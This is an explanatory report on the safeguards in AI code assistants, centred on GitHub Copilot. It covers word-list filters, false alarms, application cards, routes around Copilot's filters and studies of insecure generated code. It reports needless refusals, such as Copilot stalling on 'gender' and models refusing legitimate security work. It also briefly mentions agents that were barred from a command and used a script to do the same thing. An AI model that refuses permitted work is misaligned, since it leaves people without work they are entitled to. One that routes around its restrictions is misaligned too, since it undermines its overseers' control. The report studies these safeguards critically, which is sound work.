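# Ethical safeguards in AI code assistants such as GitHub Copilot, and how guardrails for generated code could work

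## How code assistants work and where a safeguard can act

AI code assistants use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code, to write, complete or change software for a user. GitHub Copilot, which the code-hosting company GitHub first released in 2021, brought them into common use. Other well-known assistants include Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Most of the code they write is harmless, but they can also produce a program that steals passwords, a login page that attackers can bypass, a hiring rule that marks down women, or an online shop that hides how to cancel.

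Code assistants have several safeguards, which cover some harms much better than others. Providers have focused most of their published work on requests for malicious code, and a fair amount on common security flaws. They have given far less attention to discriminatory and deceptive code that nobody asked for. This uneven coverage is partly due to how the tools are built.

### Three forms of assistant

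The oldest form is the inline suggestion, code that the assistant proposes in the editor while the user types. The user accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. The first Copilot offered only inline suggestions and completed code within a single file. *Programming by Chat* (2026) notes that it could not run code or coordinate edits across files.

With a chat assistant, the user asks in ordinary language for a function, an explanation or a fix, reads the answer and asks again. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) dates chat assistants to 2023 and 2024, and coding agents to 2025 onwards. A coding agent takes on a whole task. It edits files, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again until it has a result to submit, often as a pull request (a bundle of proposed changes that a human approves or rejects). *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the programmer's new role as reviewer,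 whereas earlier tools had left the programmer in control.

These forms overlap. Copilot now comes in all three, and *Vibe Coding* (2026) counts a fourth, the browser-based builder, which turns a description into a running web application. A builder works much like an agent but is meant for people who do not program, most of whom cannot check the code it produces.

### One request, from editor to model and back

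When a programmer types a comment asking for a function that checks passwords, the assistant sends the model much more than the comment. Salva's *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, an older guide from GitHub, describes the process. The editor gathers context, such as the open file, related files and their paths, and builds a prompt from it. The prompt goes to a proxy, a server that GitHub runs between the user and the model, and the proxy tests it. If the prompt passes, the model writes a response. The proxy then runs a second set of tests on the response, cuts or discards whatever fails, and sends the rest to the editor.

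Chat follows the same process, with the earlier conversation added to the prompt. An agent repeats the process many times for one task, and each round may end in an action, such as running a command on the user's machine, whereas an inline suggestion only displays text.

A safeguard can act before any of this starts, by controlling who has access. A provider can open its tool to anyone, or ask for proof of identity before it unlocks the strongest models. Controlling access is the one safeguard that adds information from outside the request. That information matters because penetration testing, the authorised attempt to break into a system, involves much the same steps as a real break-in. As Anthropic put it in a post on its model Claude Fable 5, the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. But checking identities is awkward at the scale of everyday use. Ansari (2026)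 points out in *Beyond Training*, a catalogue of twenty controls on the use of AI models, that customer checks for model training deal with large, identifiable buyers and long computing jobs, while everyday model use involves a very large number of small requests, many of them sent by other programs.

A content filter can check a request before the model responds. The filter may be a list of words or a classifier, which is a smaller AI model that sorts requests into allowed and blocked.

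The next place a safeguard can act is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider puts in front of every request. A provider can change them in an afternoon without retraining the model. In Copilot they include a set refusal for requests that may breach its content policies, according to GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions. There is some evidence that such instructions help. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat site improved the way Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, though that site is a general chat product, not a coding tool. But a model may not follow its instructions, and *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) states that no current training method can guarantee that it will. The paper also mentions reports of agents that were barred from using a command and used a script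 to do the same thing.

Developers can also build safeguards into the model through training. They show it examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, or reward answers that human raters prefer or that fit a written set of principles. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes these methods but does not settle whether they are reliable. A model that refuses more harmful requests can also refuse more harmless ones. In tests of security-related requests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused harmless ones more often.

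Safeguards trained into a model, unlike those on the provider's servers, remain in place when a user downloads the model and runs it at home, where prompts don't pass through a proxy. Copilot's command-line agent also lets a user bypass GitHub's servers by connecting another company's model. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents explains that prompts then go straight to that company. But further training can remove a model's refusals. Ansari therefore rates controls inside the model as removable, while controls on the platform can survive.

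After the model responds, a filter can inspect the output and catch harm that wasn't evident in the request. Copilot's filters, for instance, look for offensive text and insecure code. But an inline suggestion may be only three lines long, and lines that are harmless alone can be dangerous in the file where they are inserted. More intensive checks can run once a piece of code is finished. Static analysis inspects code for known faults without running it, and GitHub's cloud agent scans its new code this way and tries to fix any faults it finds.

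Human review is the last safeguard. Copilot applies an inline suggestion only after the user accepts it, and many agents ask permission before running a risky command. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) reviewed 167 sources on safeguards. Of these, 115 named human review as a safeguard, but only 32 evaluated any safeguard.

The best figures on permission prompts come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and they suggest that the prompts are a weak safeguard. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and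 the testers had no project of their own at stake, so people may well do better on real work. Neither caveat easily explains the decline over a session. However, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that people do review when the question is worth their time and is not asked too often.

No developer relies on only one of these safeguards. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls combining them "defence in depth", meaning that if one layer fails, another may still prevent the harm. This works only if more than one layer can detect that harm.

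### What the user asked for

The harms fall into two groups. In the first, the user asks for malicious code, such as a program that locks a victim's files for ransom. In the second, the user asks for something ordinary but gets harmful code, such as a login form with a security flaw, a function that deducts points for gender when ranking job applicants, or a subscription page with the expensive option already ticked.

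Refusing malicious requests and writing secure code require different tests, which researchers often confuse. Young and Moody (2026) distinguish them in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*. A refusal test sends a model malicious requests and counts how many it declines. A vulnerability test sends harmless programming tasks and inspects the resulting code for flaws that an attacker could use. Many benchmarks labelled "code security" are vulnerability tests. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so a high refusal rate is no evidence that the model's code is secure. Tests for bias and deceptive design resemble vulnerability tests because they also start from an ordinary task and examine the result.

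Neither refusals nor request filters can prevent this second kind of harm, because there is nothing wrong with the request. A model could avoid writing a flawed login form by refusing to write login forms, but almost any program might contain a flaw, so a model that refused whenever a flaw was possible would be useless.

Users also tend not to raise security themselves. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. An automatic scanner flagged the code in 1,214 English conversations. Secure coding came up six times in all the follow-up questions in those conversations. The models are long out of date, but there is no obvious reason why users' habits would have changed as fast.

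The safeguards therefore divide roughly as follows.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Malicious code on request | Harmful code on an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | The user's identity | Yes | No |
| Filter on requests | The prompt | Yes | No |
| System prompt | The model's instructions | Yes, by calling for a refusal | Partly, by calling for careful code |
| Training | The model's behaviour | Yes, by teaching refusal | Partly, by teaching better code |
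| Filter on output | The response | Yes | Partly, for recognisable flaws |
| Scan of finished code | The program | Seldom; it looks for faults, not purposes | Yes for known security flaws, hardly for bias or deception |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer reads | Not if the reviewer is the one who asked for it | Yes, if the reviewer looks and knows what to look for |

Insecure code has the best results in the right-hand column because many security flaws leave a recognisable pattern in the program's text. A discriminatory rule can look like ordinary arithmetic, and may show only when someone runs the program for two people who differ just in gender or religion. A deceptive web page can have faultless code, since the deception is in what the visitor sees on the screen.

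### Why most alarms can be false

Even where a filter is the right tool, most of the requests it flags may be harmless, because malicious requests are probably rare. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter flags 95 malicious requests and misses five. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its 1,094 flags are correct.

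In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on *f*. Even if the filter caught all 100 malicious requests, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to about 49%. Test results can mislead if malicious prompts are overrepresented. On a test set in which half the prompts are malicious, 99% of the original filter's flags would be correct.

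Filters seem to cause many of the needless refusals that users meet. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) counted refusals by the filter and the model separately, using general prompts rather than code. In one set of harmless prompts, the external filter blocked 24, and the model behind it refused three more. Some providers knowingly accept needless refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones.

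How much 999 false alarms matter depends on what happens after a request is flagged. A refusal leaves the user without an answer. Rerouting, which sends the request to a less capable model, lowers the quality of the answer somewhat. A second check adds a short delay. If a second filter had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, it would flag about 100 of the 1,094 requests again, and about 90 of those would be malicious. The assumption of unrelated mistakes is optimistic, because a harmless request that looks like an attack to one filter will often look like an attack to the next.

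## The list of blocked words in Copilot's first release

The first release of Copilot, in 2021, checked requests and suggestions against a list of 1,170 words. OpenAI built Codex, the model behind it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI's paper on Codex from the same year, reported that people could prompt the model into writing racist and denigrating comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores and other programmers read. The paper listed filtering the output as one possible remedy.

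Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an assistant professor of computer science at New York University, made the list public. He and his colleagues had earlier found that Copilot often suggested insecure code. GitHub had stored the list as hashes, codes computed from each word, so users could not simply read it. According to *Banned*, an NYU news item, the filter checked both the user's text and the model's output, and Copilot showed no suggestion if a listed word appeared in either.

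The list contained offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". All of these have ordinary uses in software. An order form with a menu of countries needs the first two, and a program that tabulates election results may well need the others.

Dolan-Gavitt called the approach "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries seemed meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users from offensive text. He doubted that regulation was the direct cause, though a wish to avoid it might have played a part. Altruism aside, he said, no company wants to be the subject of the next viral thread about AI going wrong. This would explain why the list included political words such as "liberal". The word offends few people, but a screenshot of Copilot finishing a sentence about liberals could have spread widely.

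GitHub was following a common practice. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces one list that was first used to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocompletions. Other developers later used it to clean a large collection of web text for training AI models, dropping every document that contained a listed word, including "sex". *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) describes two more lists. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, had a list of 114 profane words, which the paper calls subjective and even arbitrary; it did not include "goddamned". This Waifu Does Not Exist, a website of AI-generated anime characters, screened its text for hate speech with a list of more than 5.7 million words and phrases. These two lists had different targets, but the gap in their lengths suggests that there is no obvious point at which such a list is complete.

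AI Dungeon replaced each blocked word with asterisks, which was better than Copilot's approach because the player could see that a filter had acted.

### The complaint about gender

Some time after the first release, a user complained on GitHub's community forum that Copilot stopped completing code containing words such as "gender" or "sex". The user called this a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented". In the thread, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a developer in the fashion industry added that age and gender are basic categories in that business and have nothing to do with politics. A saved copy of the thread contains no reply from GitHub.

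The complaint spread to Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, where more developers described the same problem. In the thread *Copilot purposely stops working on code that contains hardcoded banned words*, a developer who worked in school technology reported in late January 2025 that it was still happening. Copilot would fill in a field for a home phone number but not one for gender. Another comment quoted a hospital employee whose team was trying to reconcile how old and new systems stored sex and gender identity. A hospital can't leave these fields out because, as another commenter pointed out, the normal range for some laboratory results depends on the patient's sex.

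Some users could not reproduce the fault. One had analysed census data with many references to gender and sexual orientation without trouble. Another asked Copilot for a script to sort contacts by gender and got it at once. A third user explained part of the contradiction by pointing out that this request had gone to Copilot's chat, while the complaints were about inline suggestions. The reports are anecdotes from people who chose to post, so they can't show how many users the problem affected or whether it varied by country or subscription.

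*GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?* describes a more careful test by an R programmer, who made a small table of figures for five Canadian cities and wrote a series of nearly identical functions, each of which looked up one column. Copilot completed the functions for population, age, income and university education. It stalled on the shares of immigrants and transgender residents, each time at the three places where the sensitive word should have come next. To check whether these were just unusual subjects on which the model had seen less code, the programmer tried the share of data scientists, which the Canadian census does not ask about, and Copilot completed that function without difficulty.

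This is one undated session by one person, who is not sure of the cause. But the control is good, and the pattern hints at where the filter acted. The words "immigrant" and "transgender" were in the table at the top of the file from the start, and Copilot still completed the other functions. A filter that blocked any prompt containing those words should have prevented those completions too. The results fit better with an output filter that cut off a suggestion when it reached a blocked word. But the forum complaint describes Copilot shutting down on most of the files in work where gender comes up often, which would better fit a prompt filter. Both could be true, since Copilot has filters at both points and the two cases may have involved different words.

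GitHub came closest to an explanation in its general FAQ, which said that Copilot's filters block offensive language in prompts and avoid suggestions in "sensitive contexts", and that GitHub was working to make them detect offensive output "more intelligently" (GitHub, 2024). GitHub did not name any of these contexts, though gender could well be one. It is also unclear whether the problem persists. Microsoft, GitHub's owner, still describes a check of prompts for "toxic or inappropriate language", but GitHub's current application card for inline suggestions lists no blocked words.

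### Why the silence looked like a bug

When a chat assistant blocks a request, the user notices the missing answer because they expected one. Inline suggestions often fail to appear for reasons unrelated to filtering, such as a dropped connection or a model with nothing useful to add, so a user who sees an empty line can't tell whether a filter blocked the suggestion. The proxy that Salva describes may also cut a response short, which is even harder to recognise as filtering because it looks as if the model stopped early.

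The instruction `assert`, which tests whether a condition holds, is common in many programming languages. One commenter on Lemmy reported that Copilot suggested nothing after the first three letters, which spell a mildly rude word, but offered a completion after the fourth. Few programmers would guess that the rude word was the reason.

GitHub's troubleshooting guide doesn't help much, because it doesn't mention content filters as a possible cause. The only cause it gives for Copilot failing in some files but not others is that an administrator has excluded those files. When a file is excluded, the editor draws a line through the Copilot icon and shows a short explanation when the user points at it. GitHub therefore already has a way to tell users that suggestions are turned off deliberately, but seems to use it only for exclusions that the customer has set.

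Telling users that a filter has acted is only a small improvement if the message gives no reason. Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilot's Obtuse 'Responsible AI' Refusal* (2024) describes a programmer who asked Copilot's chat for the difference between two labels used in software tests, `TestInitialize` and `ClassInitialize`. Copilot answered that it had redacted the response to meet "Responsible AI policies", and invited feedback. The programmer couldn't see what was wrong with the question and asked Microsoft for more detail. The issue had the most votes of any open issue on Microsoft's feedback site for its Visual Studio editor, and Microsoft still listed it as under investigation that December.

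Yet this programmer was better off than the people who wrote about gender, who had to run experiments to find out that a filter existed. The chat user knew immediately and had somewhere to report the problem. When a filter blocks text silently, users may blame a weak connection or a weak model instead of reporting a false positive, so a faulty entry can stay on a list for years.

### A violent phrase in a chatbot's code

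Word filters for code also have to deal with words in comments, in strings (text that the program handles or displays), and in the names programmers give to parts of the program. In *Ethics Testing*, Tan, Wang and Li (2026) asked ChatGPT 3.5 to insert a phrase about a stabbing into a three-line Java method (a named block of code) that prints its input.

When they asked for the phrase in the printed text, ChatGPT warned that the content might violate its usage policies, but made the change anyway. It gave the same warning when they asked for the phrase in a comment. It renamed the method after the phrase without a warning, and gave no warning for most of the edits they tried, including renaming variables.

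The evidence is limited. Tan and colleagues show results for one violent phrase and a few kinds of edit, give no count of attempts or warnings, and call the work an initial study. ChatGPT 3.5 is a general chatbot and long out of date. The difference may also be due to the phrase's spelling rather than its location. Java does not allow spaces in names, so the phrase was run together as one word in the method name but written as ordinary English in the string, and the filter may not have recognised the run-together version.

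The study is more useful for the question it raises about what a safeguard should do. Tan and colleagues argue that offensive names can hurt the programmers who read them. They cite a dispute over NetHack, an open-source game, in which one developer wanted to rename an item called the "Scroll of Genocide". They propose to collect keywords for 13 types of harmful content, insert them into harmless programs, and count a failure whenever the assistant gives no warning.

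An assistant could pass that test with a word list alone, but it would then give warnings on a lot of normal code. For example, "kill" is the standard command for stopping a running program on many systems. The proposed test has no matching set of harmless uses to measure how often this happens. Renaming a method, even tastelessly, also doesn't change what the program does. A warning is a reasonable response to an ugly name because the programmer can read it and carry on, but withholding the code would be harder to justify.

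### What a word can reveal about a program

Word lists have some advantages for inline suggestions. Looking up a word takes almost no time or computing power, which matters for a tool that has to respond while the user types. A list also gives the same result every time, whereas a classifier's output may change when the wording changes slightly. For slurs in particular, a list detects the harm directly because the word itself is offensive. If GitHub's aim was to keep slurs out of suggested comments, a list was a sensible first step.

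However, blocked words can also appear in code meant to prevent abuse. A Lemmy user writing a script to detect slurs reported in the same thread that Copilot would not work on the file containing the words to look for.

A list's consistency is also less useful to users who don't know what is on it. GitHub didn't publish the words that would stop Copilot, so users compared their experiences on a forum and reached contradictory conclusions. Publishing the list would have solved this, but it would also have made the list easier to evade and attached GitHub's name to a document full of slurs.

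A word list's false positives also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose 1% of the files programmers open contain the word "gender", and a filter blocks suggestions in all of them. A developer of patient records software, whose files nearly all contain the word, would lose the tool for most of the working day, even though the average loss across all files is only 1%. The R programmer raised a related concern that projects for disadvantaged groups might get less help from AI because their subjects count as sensitive.

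Preventing harm is a better argument for blocking "gender" than avoiding embarrassment. The user who opened the complaint guessed that the model had learned from biased data and might complete code about gender badly. One commenter on Lemmy almost welcomed the block, because software that can tell transgender people from others could do serious harm. But the hospital still needs its database, and its developers will write the code with or without Copilot. A discriminatory rule can also be written without using any of the listed words.

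Malicious code needs no special vocabulary either. A program that steals passwords and a backup program may both read a file and send its contents over the network. They differ in whose file they read, where they send the data and whether the owner agreed, and a list of blocked words can't detect any of these differences.

Replacing the list with a trained model reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems, where every request had a legitimate purpose. Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" (a program for typing commands), against 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. A list containing those terms would have blocked every such prompt. The models answered about seven in ten, so their refusals evidently depended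 on more than the terms alone, but the terms still made refusal much more likely.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found the same weakness in small open-weight models, which turned down some harmless requests because of a single word. Slurs and sexual terms ranked highest among the words that prompted refusals. The paper recommends that safety tests control for vocabulary, because a model can score well on a refusal test partly by reacting to alarming words. Its score then overstates how well it recognises harmful requests phrased in plain language.

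## What GitHub says Copilot filters now

GitHub now describes Copilot's safeguards in documents it calls application cards. In the summer of 2026 it had separate cards for inline suggestions, chat and agents. GitHub is far more open in them than it was about the 2021 word list. It explains what it filters, what it tests and which risks it leaves to the user, but gives no figures for how much harmful output the filters catch or how much harmless code they block. Its promises also differ between cards, and sometimes within a single card.

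### How firmly GitHub promises a filter

GitHub makes its firmest promise in the card for inline suggestions, where it says its content filter "detects and blocks" harmful or offensive content and insecure code. Later in the card, it says the filters are "designed to reduce" harmful output and "discourage misuse", and tells users to review the suggestions anyway. Both descriptions could fit the same filter, but a company that believed the first might skip checks it would make after reading the second. Because no filter catches everything, the second description is safer to rely on.

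GitHub promises less for chat. It writes that "at times" chat "may include" a content filter, and elsewhere that the filter works "when enabled", without explaining who enables it. This card's definition of filtering also omits insecure code, which the other two cards include. Going by the wording alone, GitHub might filter a flawed login function in an inline suggestion but not in a chat answer.

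On its page about where Copilot's models run, GitHub states much more firmly that prompts and responses pass through its filters for harmful or offensive content when the user picks a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Someone who read only the chat card couldn't tell whether the filter was on. The card's vaguer wording may be meant to cover customers who connect their own model.

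The agents card instead lists safeguards for the cloud agent that mostly limit what it can reach, though GitHub defines content filtering in the glossary. The agent works behind a firewall in a temporary environment, can change only one branch (a separate line of work within a project), and scans its new code for security faults. Spark, GitHub's browser-based builder, is the only tool on this card for which GitHub lists protections against harmful, hateful or offensive content, though the general filters probably cover the other agents too. The emphasis on access makes sense because an agent that can run commands can do serious damage without producing offensive text. But these limits mainly protect the developer's own project from accidents and intruders. They wouldn't stop a developer who asked for malicious code and copied it out of the project.

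Offensive words can get through even where a filter is active. GitHub warns that Copilot's summary of a pull request may repeat harmful or offensive terms from it. This is an exception to "detects and blocks", but a reasonable one, since a summary of a change that removes a slur may need to name the slur.

### The instruction to refuse

Besides the set refusal in the system prompt for inline suggestions, GitHub restricts the model to predicting the next edit within a defined part of the file and returning only code edits. This restriction is also a safeguard, because it leaves little room for a long abusive message or a conversation about how to attack someone's computer.

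It's unclear how the two rules fit together, because a model that may return only code edits has no natural place to put a refusal. GitHub doesn't explain what the user would see. If the editor showed nothing, the user would be in the same position as the developers whose suggestions stopped at the word "gender". GitHub also doesn't publish the instruction, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers malicious code. The cards for chat and agents list no such instruction.

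### What GitHub tests for

GitHub tests all three forms of Copilot for the same seven risks: hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material, jailbreak and code vulnerability. Protected material usually means text or code under copyright, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's rules. GitHub adapted some of the tests from Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications.

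The first four categories are standard for any chatbot. They also match the "toxic language" that the proxy checked every prompt for in Salva's older account. Only code vulnerability is specific to software.

GitHub writes test prompts meant to provoke bad responses and uses AI tools to help score the results against its own standards. For inline suggestions, it repeats the safety tests when it updates the underlying model or significantly changes the training data. It compares the results with those of the current product, and people review anything that has got worse. The safeguards stay on during testing, so the tests measure roughly what a user would see.

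This is a sensible way to notice when a new model is worse than the old one. But a new model can pass by being no worse, and GitHub doesn't publish how good the old one was. None of the cards contains a detection rate, a false positive rate or the number of test prompts, so readers can't tell from GitHub's descriptions whether the filter is usually right or its alarms are mostly false.

GitHub is also vague about what would stop a release. For chat and agents, a review board decides whether to release a new model to users. The measures GitHub names for the steps before that decision include the model's task completion rate, efficiency and speed. The board may well consider safety results too, but GitHub gives no minimum safety score.

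### Two harms missing from the list

Malicious software is not one of the seven categories. Code vulnerability is a different problem, since a program that steals passwords may contain no security flaws. A jailbreak test checks whether users can get around the rules, so it is useful only for things the rules forbid. GitHub doesn't tell customers that it tests for malicious code, but it may do so under another name, since its testers try to provoke "policy-violating outputs" among other results.

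This gap already existed when Copilot ran on Codex. *Github Copilot*, Credo AI's risk profile from that time, noted that Copilot could produce code with illicit functions, mostly when a user asked for it but possibly by accident. The content filter the profile described targeted copyright infringement.

The list also omits discriminatory decision rules. The closest category is "hate and unfairness", which GitHub doesn't define in the cards. It is listed with sexual content and violence, so it most likely refers to offensive statements about groups of people. A hiring function that subtracts five points from every woman's score contains no such statement, so a filter for hateful text would probably miss it.

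GitHub warns in all three cards that Copilot's training data may contain biases that the tool can repeat. The warning also covers a preference for certain programming languages and coding styles, which is a different kind of bias.

### The check for copied code

GitHub documents its public-code check much better than its other filters. The check looks for suggestions that match code in public repositories (projects that anyone can view on GitHub), whose authors may have restricted copying. GitHub says it compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters or roughly two to four lines, with an index of all public repositories on the site. The older version that Salva describes ignored spaces and tabs, so changing the layout wouldn't have hidden a copy.

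The user decides what happens to a match. With the setting on "Block", GitHub hides any match or near match in most Copilot products. With the setting on "Allow", Copilot can show the suggestion with links to the original code and its licence, if it finds one. Organisations make this choice for their members.

GitHub acknowledges that the index leaves out private repositories and code stored outside GitHub, and that it is refreshed only every few months. When the setting is "Allow", Copilot gives references for inline suggestions only after the user accepts them, and it doesn't check suggestions that the user has altered. GitHub says matches occur in less than 1% of suggestions. According to Salva, they are much more common in new files and projects, where Copilot has little context, so the average understates the risk for someone starting a new program.

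GitHub doesn't report how many copies the check misses, such as those in which the model has renamed a few variables. Customers can still work out roughly what this filter covers, but nobody outside GitHub can do that for the harmful content filter.

The check does very little against harmful code because it only detects copies. It could block a word-for-word copy of a public password stealer, but it would block a copied sorting function just as readily, and a newly written password stealer would pass.

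Legal risk probably explains why GitHub documents this filter so well. GitHub tells business customers that its contracts are designed to protect them if someone claims that a suggestion infringes intellectual property, provided the filter is on. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, customers must either choose "Block" or, if Copilot shows matches with references, meet further conditions. Customers therefore need to know exactly what the setting does. No comparable contract term depends on the filter for harmful content.

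### How protection changes with the form of use

The name "Copilot" covers tools with quite different protection. The table sets out what GitHub and Microsoft state about the main ones.

| Form of use | Filter for harmful content | "Block" setting for public code |
|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions | Promised | Available |
| Chat with one of Copilot's cloud models | "At times" in the chat card; promised for most models on the hosting page | Available |
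| Chat with a model connected through Copilot's settings | May apply | Not stated |
| Chat with a model on the user's own computer | May not apply | Not stated |
| Cloud agent | Not among its listed safeguards; promised for most models on the hosting page | Does not block; the session log shows matches |
| Command-line agent | Same as the cloud agent | Can fail |
| Command-line agent with the user's own provider | Bypassed | Bypassed |
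| Spark | Promised | Can fail, with no link to the original |

GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the cloud agent, then called the coding agent, doesn't support blocking, even if a company sets the public-code check to "Block". The agent writes the matching code anyway and highlights it in the session log. Someone then has to read the log, which can be long for a long task. GitHub provides no references for code that Spark has matched.

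Permission prompts vary in a similar way. GitHub writes in the agents card that all actions by the command-line agent require explicit permission, but elsewhere in the card it explains that users can grant every permission in advance, and typically do so when they want the agent to work by itself.

Protection also depends on the model. GitHub warns that Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, may be "less aligned" than Copilot's other models and has an elevated risk of producing harmful content. It advises customers to run their own tests before enabling it. GitHub's filters apply to this model too, so the warning suggests that GitHub doesn't expect them to make up for a less aligned model. Claude Fable 5 has an extra safeguard: Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs to run its own classifiers for harmful use. Some companies may see that as a drawback, since GitHub has an agreement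 that Anthropic will not retain data from most other Claude features in Copilot.

### Connecting another company's model

Users can also replace the models in Copilot's chat with their own choice by entering an API key, a code that identifies a paying customer to a model provider. GitHub extended this option to business customers of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and turned it on by default (*Bring your own language model key in VS Code now available*, 2026). The option also works with models that run on the user's own computer. It doesn't apply to inline suggestions.

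Whether Copilot's filters apply depends on how the user connects the model. When a customer adds a key in Copilot's settings, GitHub says responses still pass through its servers and may go through content filtering. For the Visual Studio editor, Microsoft warns that output from such models comes directly from the provider and may not pass through Copilot's filters. The command-line agent sends nothing through GitHub's servers when it uses such a model, and GitHub doesn't require the user to log in.

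Visual Studio Code's *AI language models in VS Code* describes an older chat mode that can run without a GitHub account, a Copilot subscription or an internet connection. Without a connection, responses can't pass through GitHub's filters. Microsoft plans to remove this mode in February 2027.

Copilot now also offers its own downloadable model. According to Visual Studio Code, local models might not use the same safety filters as Copilot's cloud models and might be easier to manipulate with malicious instructions. If the user allows it, Copilot can choose between the local and cloud models for each request, so the filtering may change from one request to the next. A label shows which responses came from the local model. This affects few people for now because the model needs a graphics processor with at least 96 GB of memory.

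These routes probably add little to what a determined attacker can do. Anyone who can connect an unfiltered model to Copilot could also use that model without Copilot, and the large commercial providers have their own safeguards. The greater risk is to ordinary users, who may assume that Copilot's filters have checked everything in the Copilot window.

### What GitHub leaves to the user

In the card for inline suggestions, GitHub states that users "assume all risks" of generated code, including security flaws, bugs and infringement of intellectual property. Under its terms of service, in force since April 2026, GitHub provides output "as-is", doesn't guarantee that it is free of vulnerabilities, and makes the user responsible for reviewing and testing it before use.

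Users must also indemnify GitHub (cover its costs) if Copilot output they have built into a product leads to a claim. For copyright claims, organisations can get the opposite arrangement, in which GitHub must defend them. Terms.Law, a legal website that relied partly on an automated reading of the terms, describes this as a feature of the plans for organisations. An individual subscriber may therefore carry a risk that GitHub carries for a large company using the same suggestion.

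In all three cards, GitHub tells customers to be careful when they use Copilot's suggestions for "consequential decisions", meaning decisions that could significantly affect someone's access to things such as work, housing, healthcare, insurance or government benefits. It says customers should make sure that the people affected can understand how the decision is made, appeal against it and update the data behind it.

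This is good advice, and the closest the cards come to addressing discriminatory code. But GitHub doesn't promise that Copilot will add a warning when a developer asks for a function to rank job applicants, or that it will leave gender out of the score. Developers could also easily miss that the advice applies to generated code, because much of it reads as if the AI itself will make the decision. A hiring rule that Copilot wrote may run for years as ordinary software in a company where nobody thinks of it as AI.

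Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services has the same difficulty. It forbids customers from making consequential decisions about people without appropriate human oversight. The rule plainly covers an application that uses a Microsoft model to recommend whom to hire, but less clearly covers a fixed formula that Copilot helped write.

### The argument over shared responsibility

GitHub calls responsible AI "a shared commitment" between itself and its customers. There are good reasons for this. Copilot may see only a few files, while the customer knows what the program is for, whom it will affect and which laws apply. The same function for sorting people by religion could be part of a census analysis or an illegal hiring system. Customers also choose the settings and the model, and it would be odd to hold GitHub responsible for the output of a model that someone else connected.

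The main objection is that GitHub leaves most of the risk to users without giving them the information to manage it. A company could sensibly review less code if it knew the filter missed 2% of common security flaws than if it knew the filter missed 60%. Without a figure, the only safe course is to review everything as if there were no filter, but few people work like that. Users of Claude Code, for example, approve nearly all of its permission prompts. GitHub warns in the cards that people may accept faulty output because the mistakes are hard to see.

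Spark is the clearest case. GitHub offers it to designers, product managers and others as a way to build web applications without writing code. GitHub tells them to always check the application in a preview, and to review the code if they are comfortable doing so. A preview is unlikely to show that strangers can read the customer database, or that the application scores women lower than men.

The contracts also give GitHub little financial reason to do better. Terms.Law concludes that GitHub's terms are designed to keep customers from recovering losses caused by insecure or broken code. Software companies have long sold products on similar terms. But the people most exposed to a discriminatory program or a data leak, such as job applicants and patients, never agreed to any terms and had no chance to review the code.

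GitHub could answer the objection by publishing error rates, a much smaller step than accepting liability for everything Copilot writes. The rates would depend on the test prompts, and very detailed results might help people evade the filters. But GitHub already runs the tests, and it could still publish an overall rate for each category. Anthropic reports how often its models refuse malicious and harmless requests in Claude Code.

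## Insecure code and the filters and scans meant to stop it

GitHub doesn't publish its test results for insecure code, but outside researchers have measured the problem since Copilot came out in 2021. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) started from a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, which the American non-profit MITRE updates every year. For each weakness they could test, they wrote three scenarios, which were short, unfinished programs whose obvious next lines might contain the flaw. They asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each one and discarded those that wouldn't compile. They then checked the rest for that flaw only, by hand or with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool. Including extra scenarios on prompt wording and hardware design, they tested 1,689 programs from 89 scenarios and found that about 40% were vulnerable.

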